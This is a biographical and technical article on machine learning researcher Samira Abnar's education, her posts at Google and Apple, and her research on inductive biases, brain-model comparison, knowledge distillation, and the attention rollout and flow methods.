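# Samira Abnar: her career and research at Amsterdam, Google and Apple

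## Education, posts and collaborators

Samira Abnar is a machine learning researcher who studies how a neural network's design affects what it learns. She is best known for attention rollout and attention flow, two methods she published in 2020 with her doctoral supervisor, Willem Zuidema. Both trace information inside a transformer, the kind of network behind current large language models, back to the input words. She has also compared language models with recordings of human brain activity, studied how far improvements in pretraining (the first, general stage of training) carry over to other tasks, and looked for the best balance between a model's size and the computation it uses. She earned her first two degrees in Tehran and her doctorate in Amsterdam, worked at Google while still a doctoral student, and was at Apple by July 2022.

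### Language models and inductive bias

A neural network is in effect a very large formula whose numbers, called parameters, are adjusted during training until its outputs fit a set of examples. A neural language model is a network trained to predict missing or upcoming words from the text around them. Abnar's thesis, *Inductive Biases for Learning Natural Language* (2023), concentrated on two families of such models. One is the recurrent network, which reads a text one item at a time and carries a limited memory forward. The common variant, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that control what the memory keeps. To get the verb right in "the dogs behind the fence bark", a recurrent network has to remember that "dogs" is plural while it reads the three words in between.

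A transformer can skip the wait. In each of its layers, every position in the text can draw information directly from other positions, and the share that one position gives to another is called an attention weight. Leaving out some machinery, the new content of position i is

xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where xᵢ is what the position held before, vⱼ is the information on offer at position j, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to one over all j. The first term, xᵢ, is there because of the residual connection, a link that adds a layer's input to its output, so that a position keeps much of its own information. After a dozen layers of this every position holds a blend of many words. The attention weights of a late layer therefore describe shares of blends, which is the difficulty that rollout and flow address.

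The phrase "inductive bias" in the thesis title means anything in a learning system, apart from the data, that determines how the system generalises to cases it has not seen. A learner needs some bias because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, and without a preference among them it could only memorise. Some designs rule out certain solutions, while others allow every solution but favour some, a preference that enough evidence can overturn. Children seem to have similar biases. For example, they tend to take a new word as the name of a whole object rather than of a part. In a neural network, the bias may come from the architecture, the starting values or the training objective, and it is hard to measure directly. Abnar suggests consistency as one indirect sign. If a model ends up behaving in much the same way regardless of its random starting values and which portion of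 the data it saw, its inductive bias is probably strong.

### Tehran and Amsterdam

According to her personal website, Abnar has bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from the University of Tehran and worked part-time as a software developer for an interactive television company during her master's. The website gives no years for the degrees and is out of date, still describing her as a PhD candidate. Her entry in the PhD programme of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) lists her as a candidate from 2016 to 2023. In it, she wrote that her group used brain data as "a biological reference" for inspecting what neural networks learn about language, and that the ultimate goals were to build machines that generalise as people do and to understand the brain better.

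Jelle Zuidema, who publishes as Willem, supervised Abnar's doctorate, with Wilker Aziz as co-supervisor, according to the University of Amsterdam's notice of the defence, *Inductive Biases for Learning Natural Language*. The Language in Interaction consortium, which the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research subsidises, funded the work. Abnar defended the thesis on 24 April 2023 (ILLC, *PhD Defense, Samira Abnar*, 2023).

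Lisa Beinborn and Rochelle Choenni, two other collaborators from Abnar's time in Amsterdam, joined her and Zuidema on a 2019 workshop paper, *Blackbox Meets Blackbox*, which compares language models with one another and with brain recordings. According to the thesis, Abnar designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper with Zuidema, who guided the research. Beinborn took part in the discussions and helped revise earlier versions, and Choenni contributed to the discussions and some of the visualisations.

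Abnar's most frequent co-author from 2020 to 2022 was Mostafa Dehghani, then a researcher at Google. The first of their joint papers covered here, *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020), was part of her doctoral work. In it, they studied whether a student model that learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs also picks up the teacher's inductive bias. When the paper appeared in June 2020, Abnar listed her affiliation as Amsterdam and Dehghani listed his as Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups.

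### Google

By then Abnar had spent one summer at Google. Her website lists two internships there, one in 2018 with the natural language understanding team at Google Research and one in 2020 at Google Brain.

The 2018 internship led to a paper on reading comprehension, *Incremental Reading for Question Answering* (Abnar, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2019). Most question-answering systems of the day took in a whole passage before answering. The paper's system split the passage into slices, processed each slice in both directions, and passed a summary of the text so far on to the next slice. With slices of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), it did about as well as the original system on SQuAD, a standard set of questions whose answers are short spans of a passage. A version that could also stop early scored almost as well with slices of 128 tokens (0.77 against 0.78), but it skipped only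 about 8% of the text, where perfectly timed stops would have skipped about 15%. The practical gain was small, but the reasoning behind the design is closer to her later work, since she and her co-authors argued that reading in order might itself be a useful inductive bias.

The second internship is harder to separate from what came after it. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), from November 2020, lists Abnar under Google Research. It introduced a benchmark for transformers redesigned to handle long inputs with less computation. An ordinary transformer compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Many groups had proposed more efficient designs, but each had chosen its own tasks to test them on. Tay and colleagues tested ten of these designs on the same six tasks, with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. They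 used no pretraining, so that the effect of the architecture would not be confused with the effect of extra data.

The shortcuts had different strengths and weaknesses. On inputs of 4,000 tokens, the Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the ordinary transformer. But it scored only 18% on nested list operations, a task with ten possible answers, while the ordinary transformer scored 36%. The Performer did best at deciding whether a dashed path joins two points in a small image, but no model learned anything on the largest version of that task. BigBird had the highest average score, 55.0, barely above the ordinary transformer's 54.4. Tay and colleagues obtained these results with fixed settings and warned that carefully tuning each model might change the ranking.

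Abnar's Google affiliation then continued well past the summer of 2020. She had a google.com address and a Brain team affiliation in June 2021, when Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, took up the problem of moving a model to a new kind of data without new labels: tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, for instance. A common remedy is self-training, in which the model labels the new data itself and then learns from the labels it is most confident about. This works best when the new data include some cases that lie part of the way between old and new. Their method, GIFT, manufactures such cases where none exist. It takes the network's internal representation of an old example, zˢ, and of a new one, zᵗ, and trains on the mixture

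(1 − λ)zˢ + λzᵗ

while λ rises from 0 to 1, so that the model starts on familiar ground and ends on the new data. On artificially blurred photographs GIFT reached 54.5% accuracy, against 31.1% for repeated self-training. On four datasets where the change was a natural one the two methods came out close: GIFT was slightly ahead on two, level on one and slightly behind on the fourth. The method seems to earn its keep mainly where the intermediate cases really are missing.

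Hanie Sedghi was the last-named author on that paper. Four months later, she, Abnar and Dehghani joined with Behnam Neyshabur to publish *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021), which examined more than 4,800 image-recognition models. According to its acknowledgements, most of the work was done while Abnar was "a student researcher at Google Research, Brain team".

Abnar therefore held one Google post that her website does not list under that name. It may have been a continuation of her 2020 internship, but its start and end dates are not public. Her long run of Google affiliations fits a connection that lasted longer than one summer. None of this suggests that she was a regular employee, and she remained a PhD candidate in Amsterdam throughout.

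### Apple

The earliest evidence of Abnar at Apple dates from July 2022, nine months before her defence. *GAUDI* (Bautista, Guo et al., 2022) lists twelve authors, with Abnar third, all affiliated with Apple. She probably arrived earlier in 2022 or before, since the research must have taken some time, but the affiliation doesn't show her start date or job title, and she could have begun as an intern.

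GAUDI was a departure from work on language. It generates three-dimensional indoor scenes through which a viewer can move a virtual camera. This is difficult because the camera must not pass through walls, so a sensible path depends on the room. Bautista and colleagues therefore gave each recorded walk through a room two codes, one for the scene and one for the path, and adjusted both until a decoder network could reconstruct the recorded images from them. They then trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise step by step into plausible data, to produce new pairs of codes. GAUDI can also generate scenes from a text description or an image.

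*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), which compares how ten architectures improve with size, seems to contradict the Apple date. It came out in the same month and lists all ten authors, including Abnar, under "Google Research & DeepMind". But papers commonly give the affiliation under which people did the work, and a line covering a whole group is weak evidence about any one member. The project probably dates from her time as a student researcher.

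By March 2023, a month before her defence, Abnar was publishing with Apple colleagues again. *Diffusion Probabilistic Fields* (Zhuang, Abnar and colleagues, 2023) lists her under the same affiliation number as Josh Susskind and Miguel Ángel Bautista, who were both at Apple when they worked on GAUDI. Diffusion models usually need a denoising network designed for each type of data. Zhuang and colleagues instead treated images, three-dimensional shapes and signals on curved surfaces as functions that assign a value to every point, so they could use one network design for all of them.

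Susskind is the collaborator common to these generative models and her later work on language. He co-authored *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parallel sub-networks to process each token. Abnar, Harshay Shah and Vimal Thilak are credited as core contributors. She also published with others in the same period. ML Anthology's index of her papers, *Abnar, Samira*, includes a 2024 conference paper on adapting CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and a second mixture-of-experts paper from 2025, on converting pretrained models.

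Abnar's affiliation with Apple can last be confirmed in July 2025. Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2025* (2025), the company's programme for that month's conference in Vancouver, lists her for the mixture-of-experts poster. It gives the home institutions of outside collaborators, such as MIT for Shah, but gives none for her. She is absent from Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026* (2026), but that programme covers only people with a paper, a talk or some other role at the conference, so her absence is weak evidence about where she works.

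## Comparing language models with each other and with the brain

In her thesis, Abnar asked which inductive biases are useful or necessary for learning language, and whether people have similar biases. Psychologists have proposed, for example, that a child's working memory starts small and grows, so that the child learns simple structures first. Abnar argued that if a design choice reliably made a network process language more like people do, that would be further evidence that the matching bias matters in human learning. Networks suit this test because they are much easier to inspect than brains, and because a researcher can give them a mild preference, such as one for hierarchical structure, without dictating the solution.

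Test scores alone don't show how a model solves a task, because two models may reach the same score in different ways. One may use a shortcut, as when an image classifier relies on an irrelevant feature that accompanies the object throughout the training data. For the same reason, a human-level score doesn't show that a model solves the task as humans do. Abnar therefore called for testing models on a wide range of tasks and domains, and for studying the solutions they learn as well as their results. She also thought that understanding why models succeed and fail can help researchers build better ones and is necessary for knowing when people can rely on them.

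By 2023, larger models with more data were beating networks that researchers had tailored to single tasks, which seemed to make designed-in biases unnecessary. Abnar answered this objection by arguing that even unlimited data would leave gaps, where a model's inductive bias determines what it does. She conceded that it may be impossible to say which biases are crucial without specifying how much data the model has.

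### Comparing similarities

Two networks are hard to compare directly because their internal numbers have no shared meaning. One network may represent a word with 768 numbers and another with 1,024, and the tenth number in one has no inherent connection to the tenth in the other. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by testing whether two systems treat the same pairs of items as similar.

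Take the words "dog", "cat" and "car". The first step is to measure, inside each system separately, how similar its representations of each pair are. Abnar usually used the cosine, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Three imaginary systems might give these values:

| Pair | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
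| dog, car | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| cat, car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The second step is to correlate the columns. The two animals are close together in both A and B, and the correlation between these columns is about 0.99 even though their values differ. The correlation between A and C is about −0.56. A real study needs far more than three pairs, but N items give N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 words give 499,500.

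One of the systems can also be a brain, with a scan in place of the list of numbers, which is why neuroscientists were already using the technique. But its standard form counts every feature equally, so thousands of irrelevant features can obscure a few informative ones.

In *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019), Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues used a variant of the method, representational stability analysis (ReStA), in which the two columns come from the same model under two conditions that differ in one factor. A high correlation means that the factor has little effect on how the model organises its representations.

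They varied the context, giving each model the words of a chapter from the first Harry Potter book at first with no context, then with the earlier words of the same sentence, then with more and more preceding sentences. The models ELMo and GoogleLM each had two LSTM layers. BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, had twelve layers. The Universal Sentence Encoder was also a transformer, but it was trained to represent whole sentences.

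In the LSTM models, representations stopped changing much after about three sentences of context, and the first layer was less sensitive to context than the second. Abnar and colleagues suggested that the first layer handles local context and the second something more global. BERT's representations kept changing with each added sentence, which fits a transformer's direct access to every position.

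The layers within each LSTM model were also more alike than BERT's. The similarity between the first and last layers was about 0.75 in one LSTM model and 0.80 in the other, compared with about 0.35 in BERT. The paper acknowledges that this gap is partly an artefact, because BERT has ten layers between its first and last, while each LSTM model has only two layers in total.

BERT's representations were closer to those of the LSTM models than to those of the Universal Sentence Encoder, even though BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder are both transformers. This may be because BERT and the LSTM models all learned by predicting words. In her thesis, Abnar extended the comparison to more transformers and found that size mattered surprisingly little. In models of the same family with 12 and 24 layers, the representations mostly followed the same path from first layer to last, but those in the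 12-layer model changed more from one layer to the next.

### From single nouns to a story

Abnar's first brain study dealt with isolated words. In *Experiential, Distributional and Dependency-based Word Embeddings have Complementary Roles* (2017), Abnar, Ahmed and colleagues compared eight kinds of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Some were based on which words appear near each other in large collections of text. Others were based on people's ratings of how they experience a thing through their senses, or on counts of how often a noun occurs with 25 chosen verbs.

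The brain data were public fMRI scans of nine people, who saw each of 60 nouns six times with a line drawing. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. For each participant, the researchers trained a simple network to predict the scan for a noun from its embedding, leaving two nouns out of the training data each time. They then checked whether the predicted scans for those two nouns matched the right nouns, which guessing would get right half the time.

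All eight embeddings beat chance. The best neural embedding at predicting scans, a version of word2vec that takes account of grammatical relations, reached 81% accuracy. GloVe, a general-purpose embedding that summarises which words occur together, was the easiest to predict from scans, with 90% accuracy. The 25-verb features, which earlier researchers had designed for this dataset, predicted scans well but were much harder to recover from them. Abnar concluded that researchers could use general-purpose embeddings instead of designing new features for every study.

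The evidence for "complementary roles" is weaker. The embeddings did make different mistakes. The grammatical word2vec, for example, performed worst on "fly", probably because it had mainly learned it as a verb. But combining this model with the 25-verb features raised accuracy only to 82%, and combining it with the human ratings brought no gain. The ranking also varied between participants.

Abnar acknowledged that isolated nouns are a poor sample of language, and researchers have since moved well beyond them. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) surveys datasets that include 43 hours of recordings from ten people watching films, and 10,948 trials in which one person with electrodes in the brain attempted to speak.

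Abnar next turned to the Harry Potter chapter, which eight people had read in a scanner at one word every half second. The scanner took an image every two seconds, so each scan covers four words. She and her colleagues kept the 16 brain regions that responded most alike across readers, about 10,000 voxels per person, and compared them with the language models by representational similarity analysis. Similarity peaked when they matched each scan to words from four seconds earlier, which is reassuring because blood oxygen takes four to six seconds to respond fully.

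The LSTM models were closest to the brain data, ahead of both the transformers and GloVe. According to the paper, this "could show" that the LSTMs' learning biases are closer to what happens in the brain.

Other results from the same experiment make that reading doubtful. In both LSTM models the first layer matched the brain better than the second, although the second integrates more context. More context didn't improve the match either, and it reduced the similarity for GoogleLM's second layer, BERT's last layer and the Universal Sentence Encoder. If recurrence brought models closer to the brain by carrying a story forward, the second layer and longer contexts should have matched better. The authors suspected that the scans mostly reflected shallow processing of nearby words.

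The data were also noisy. Different regions of one person's brain resembled each other more (0.40) than the same region did in different people (0.12), which the authors called counterintuitive. They warned that every model's similarity to the brain was very low. Abnar later tried to decode simple facts directly from the scans, such as whether a word was inside quotation marks, but accuracy was below chance.

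### Does recurrence make a model more like the brain?

In the summary of her thesis, Abnar wrote that recurrence "has a significant role" in helping models learn structures in a way more similar to the human brain, a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, who in 2020 compared language models on several sets of brain recordings and found that transformers predicted them best. Both results may be correct as measurements. Schrimpf and colleagues used regression, which can pick out the features of a model that track brain activity and ignore the rest, whereas Abnar's method weighted all features equally. Her brain comparison also included no transformer trained to predict the next word. Still, the advantage of recurrent models did not hold up with a different measure and different datasets, which suggests that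 recurrence alone does not make models more brain-like.

Abnar had helped show how fragile such rankings can be. In *Robust Evaluation of Language–Brain Encoding Experiments* (2019), Beinborn, Abnar and Choenni pointed out that the field had no standard way to evaluate these experiments, which made results hard to compare. They applied one consistent setup to several fMRI datasets, checked how the measures responded to randomised data, and examined how voxel selection affected the results. Citing this work in her thesis, Abnar wrote that the type of brain signal and the method of correlation can significantly change a study's conclusions. The recurrence result comes from one dataset with eight readers and depends almost entirely on one measure.

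The experiment also can't separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of training, because it compared ready-made models. ELMo and GoogleLM had learned from a different body of text than BERT, and with a different objective. Pasquiou and colleagues took up this issue in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal*, where they asked how the type and size of the training text affect a model's fit to brain activity.

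More recent work has cast doubt on the scores. A March 2025 preprint by Nima Hadidi and colleagues, cited in *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for comparing models of brain activity, attributes apparent alignment between language models and brains to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. On one dataset, three simple confounds (sentence length, sentence position and context-free word embeddings) explain most of the score that trained language models achieve.

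*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (November 2026) has some of the controls that the recurrence claim lacks. It compares five models trained on simple stories with twenty trained on computer code, using repeated training runs. It averages each model's score over all twelve layers, which prevents anyone from choosing the best-scoring layer afterwards. For most of its datasets, it also keeps each passage entirely in either the training data or the test data. The paper attributes brain-aligned representations to training on natural language. This does not settle the recurrence claim, but a fair test of recurrence would need the same kind of design. For now, Abnar's brain data give a reason to run that test but little basis for predicting its result.

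### Taking recurrence apart

Her evidence that recurrence helps with grammar is much stronger. In the 2020 distillation paper, Abnar and colleagues split the recurrent inductive bias into three parts: reading in sequence, passing information through a limited memory, and applying the same parameters at every step.

They tested models on subject-verb agreement, with about 121,000 training sentences and a million test sentences. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model must choose "are" over "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A misleading noun like this is called an attractor. Because most sentences have few attractors or none, the researchers also grouped sentences by number of attractors and averaged accuracy over the groups, to give the hard cases more weight.

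Abnar and her colleagues added features of recurrence to an ordinary transformer. They hid later words from each position to imitate sequential reading, and used the same parameters in every layer, as the Universal Transformer does, to imitate the way a recurrent network shares its parameters.

| Model | Parts of recurrence | All sentences | Average over attractor groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 95.4% | 71.7% |
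| Transformer, later words hidden | sequence | 96.4% | 74.2% |
| Universal Transformer, later words hidden | sequence, shared parameters | 96.9% | 80.6% |
| LSTM | all three | 97.7% | 92.8% |

Accuracy rises at every step, and on the full test set it varies less between training runs, which fits Abnar's view that consistency is a sign of a strong bias. The transformers had enough capacity, since they did slightly better than the LSTM on the training sentences.

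However, the table doesn't isolate the three parts equally well. No model adds the memory bottleneck alone. The largest jump, from 80.6% to 92.8%, comes with the switch to an LSTM, which differs from a Universal Transformer in many ways besides the bottleneck. The Universal Transformer also only approximates an LSTM's parameter sharing, because it reuses parameters from layer to layer, while an LSTM reuses them from word to word. The thesis's claim that each of the three parts matters is therefore well supported for sequence, fairly well supported for shared parameters, and untested for the bottleneck.

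A second version of the experiment used models trained only to predict the next word. The smaller transformer did this better than the larger LSTM, with a perplexity of 55.3 against 56.7 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better). But it was worse at subject-verb agreement, averaging 92.6% across attractor groups against the LSTM's 94.0%.

### What a student takes from its teacher

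If the LSTM's advantage comes from its design, it isn't obvious that a model with another design could acquire it. Abnar and colleagues tried to pass it on by knowledge distillation, in which the student's target is the teacher's probabilities, for example 90% "are" and 10% "is", and not the correct answer. Training minimises

−Σₓ Pₜ(x) log Pₛ(x)

where Pₜ and Pₛ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to answer x. The student has no access to the teacher's internal workings.

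With an LSTM as teacher, the ordinary transformer rose from 95.4% to 96.0% on the full test set, closing about a quarter of its gap to the LSTM. The transformer with later words hidden rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, closing roughly three-fifths of its gap, and the Universal Transformer rose from 96.9% to 97.5%, closing roughly three-quarters. So the student models that already shared more of the LSTM's design got closer to it.

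The results for next-word prediction were mixed. With the larger LSTM as its teacher, the larger transformer's score on agreement rose from 91.9% to 93.0%. The smaller transformer's score fell from 92.6% without a teacher to 92.0% with an LSTM teacher, and was lower still with transformer teachers.

Experiments on images gave a clearer result. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so it responds to a digit in much the same way wherever it appears. A plain network, or multilayer perceptron, has no such bias. The researchers trained both on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on rescaled and shifted ones.

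| Network | Ordinary digits | Rescaled | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Plain, trained on correct labels | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Plain, with a plain teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Plain, with a convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |

The student trained only on ordinary digits, so the teacher's probabilities for those digits must have carried some information about how to handle unfamiliar ones. The plain teacher helped much less, which rules out distillation itself as the main cause. Other traits also transferred. Students' confidence matched their accuracy better, their mistakes overlapped more with the teacher's, and their internal similarity tables came to resemble the teacher's.

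Even so, 51% is far below 98%. A further experiment in the thesis suggests why. When Abnar distilled a convolutional teacher into a plain network using shifted digits, the student reached 98% on shifted digits but only 53% on rescaled ones. A convolutional network trained on shifted digits reached 97% on rescaled ones. The student had learned how its teacher behaves on one kind of image, but not the built-in property that lets the teacher generalise to others. Abnar's phrase, transferring "the effects of inductive biases", describes this accurately, while the paper's shorter title slightly overstates it.

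The effects can also fade. When Abnar stopped the distillation partway and continued training on correct answers, students kept some of their advantage, but she found no guarantee that they always would. The gains lasted better when teacher and student had trained at the same time. She also warned that distillation, which companies and researchers commonly use to make models smaller, may pass on a teacher's unwanted biases, including those it learned from its training data.

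## Tracing a transformer's attention back to the input words

Abnar's grammar experiments measured how often a transformer picks the right verb, but not which words it relies on. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) showed why attention weights in the upper layers are an unreliable guide to those words. Researchers often use attention weights to explain a model's output. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, a high weight on "key" would suggest that the model had found the subject. The paper proposed attention rollout and attention flow as corrections.

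Information from different words mixes from layer to layer, so a high attention weight on the position of "cabinets" may mean that the model is using "key". In the six-layer model that Abnar and Zuidema examined, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform, yet the model still got 96% of its verbs right.

The paper appeared during a dispute over whether attention explains anything. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace had argued that it does not. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) restates their two conditions for a faithful explanation: attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and no other set of weights should lead to the same prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied by treating attention as one plausible explanation among several. Abnar and Zuidema accepted that attention is not the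 same as explanation, but thought it could still be informative. Their methods can bring attention closer to other measures of importance but can't make it unique, because two sets of weights that lead to the same prediction will usually produce different rollouts.

### Rollout and flow

Both methods start by correcting for the residual connection. If V stands for what all the positions hold and W for the table of attention weights, a layer produces

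V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, which passes every position's content on unchanged. Each row of W + I adds up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

This assumes that every position gets half its new content from the residual connection and half from attention. In a real model, the shares depend on the sizes of the vectors the layer adds together. A transformer layer also has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each have their own set of attention weights. For simplicity, the paper averages these weights across the heads.

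Rollout treats each entry of A as a proportion. If a position in layer two takes 75% of its content from a position in layer one, which took 90% of its content from a certain word, then 67.5% came from that word by that route. Adding up all the routes is the same as multiplying the matrices, so for a model with L layers the rollout is

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Attention flow treats the same entries as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and whatever enters a junction must leave it. A word's score is the most that can flow between it and the chosen position in the upper layer. Because routes can share pipes, their capacities can't generally be added together, so a maximum-flow algorithm computes the score.

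A model with two words and two layers is small enough to work out by hand. Let the attention weights be

W₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] and W₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

where each inner bracket gives the weights of one position. In the top layer, the first position attends equally to both positions below it, so raw attention gives 0.5 and 0.5. The residual correction changes the matrices to

A₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] and A₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]

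For rollout, multiply along each route and add:

- Word 1: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.675 + 0.05 = 0.725
- Word 2: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.075 + 0.2 = 0.275

For flow, take the narrower pipe on each route and add, which is safe here because the two routes to a given word share no pipe:

- Word 1: min(0.75, 0.9) + min(0.25, 0.2) = 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95
- Word 2: min(0.75, 0.1) + min(0.25, 0.8) = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35

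The flow scores add up to 1.30 because the method computes each word's flow separately, as if the other word were using none of the capacity. Dividing by the total gives about 0.73 and 0.27, almost the same as rollout. Both methods give the first word most of the weight, although the top layer's weights are even. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ without the residual correction would give 0.6 and 0.4, so the correction accounts for more than half of the shift away from even weights.

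The two methods differ more in larger models. Rollout tends to single out a few words, while flow spreads its scores over a group of important ones. Flow also takes longer to compute. For d layers and n tokens, the paper gives a running time of O(d n²) for rollout and O(d² n⁴) for flow, so doubling the length of a text multiplies rollout's running time by four and flow's by sixteen. The rollout figure fits tracing a single position, but multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps per layer.

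### Tests on grammar and sentiment

According to her thesis, Abnar designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Mostafa Dehghani, who is not listed as an author, helped design the experiments and revise the text. Zuidema supervised the research and also revised the text.

The main test used the small six-layer transformer, trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The model's prediction comes from a special classification token added to the sentence, so the test examined which words influence that token. Abnar and Zuidema compared the attention scores with two other measures of word importance on 2,000 sentences. Blank-out replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Input gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's representation. The table gives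 the average rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the words identically.

| Compared with | Attention score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Input gradients | Raw | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Input gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
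| Input gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both methods clearly beat raw attention on blank-out, and flow has the better results overall. But raw attention in the first layer, where the words have not yet mixed, scores 0.69 and 0.53, nearly as high as rollout in the last layer. The experiment therefore shows that rollout and flow repair the upper layers' weights, but not that they reveal much more than the first layer's raw attention does. Results also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39 in the last layer.

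Single examples suggest how the methods might be used. In one sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, which could explain the mistake. Abnar and Zuidema also hid the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of … love" and had a pretrained BERT model fill it in. Only flow's scores matched the model's choice between "his" and "her".

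The results on sentiment analysis were poor. On 100 examples from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar later wrote in her thesis that a low correlation isn't necessarily a bad sign, because blank-out and similar measures are themselves imperfect. That is fair, but their imperfection also makes the high correlations on grammar weaker evidence.

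### Decoders and deep models

Abnar and Zuidema warned that they were making many simplifying assumptions and had tested only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. In a decoder, the design behind most chatbots, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which biases both methods towards the start of the text. For example, in a decoder reading two words, the first position can draw only on itself. If the second divides its attention equally between the two, the residual correction means that in each layer it keeps 75% of its own content and takes 25% from the first. After twelve layers, rollout attributes about 97% of the second position to the first word, even though the second position attended equally to both in every layer.

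The paper recommended adjusting for how many words each position can attend to. Metzger, Siber and colleagues worked out such an adjustment for flow in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022). They divided the raw flows so that, if all attention weights were equal, every word would receive the same score whatever its position.

Depth creates a related problem in encoders. Each multiplication averages the rows of the rollout matrix, so the rows become more alike. In the two-word example, the two positions' scores for the first word differ by 0.7 after one layer (0.9 and 0.2) and by 0.49 after two (0.725 and 0.235). *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measured this effect in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. On a scale from 0 (all rows the same) to 1, the largest difference between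 rows was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. In the deeper models, rollout gives nearly the same scores for every position, so it can't show how the position being explained differs from the others. The shared scores still contain some information, since they were further from uniform in trained models than in untrained ones.

This affects one of Abnar's uses of rollout. In her thesis she estimated the "attention span" of several language models, roughly the average distance between a position and the words it draws on. Raw attention gave erratic results, while rollout gave smooth curves that levelled off in the upper layers, with the smaller and larger versions of BERT ending at the same value. She took the smoothness as a sign that rollout was more reliable, but some of it probably comes from the repeated averaging.

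*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found a similar loss of detail in six pretrained models, including BERT and a Llama model with three billion parameters. Rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences. Three of the six models were not decoders, so the bias towards early words can't fully explain this loss.

### What attention weights leave out

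Even a perfect account of attention would cover only part of a transformer. A position's contribution depends on its vector as well as its attention weight, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector close to zero changes almost nothing. Rollout and flow also leave out the feed-forward layers, which transform each position's content after attention has mixed it.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, added that rollout doesn't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. In a review that calls a film "dull but beautifully shot", the word "dull" counts against a positive verdict, but rollout can only give it a positive share. Rollout also doesn't depend on which answer is being explained, so it produces the same map for "cat" as for "dog" in a photograph of both.

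Their alternative keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but changes what goes into it. For each layer they use

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ∇A is the gradient of the chosen answer with respect to the attention weights, R is a relevance score passed back from that answer through the whole network, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign discards negative values. They tested the method on image classifiers, which treat small patches of a picture as tokens. One test checked how well the highlighted area matched the outline of the object. Another removed the highest-scoring pixels first, which should make the classifier's accuracy collapse quickly.

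| Method | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background | Accuracy as top-scoring pixels disappear (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 67.8% | 24.0 |
| Rollout | 73.5% | 20.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 79.7% | 17.0 |

Rollout again improved on raw attention, and the gradient-based method improved on rollout. Most of the second gain came from the method's new components, since Chefer and colleagues still got 78.3% of pixels right when they used only the last attention layer, without multiplying across layers. They left flow out of the comparison because it was too slow.

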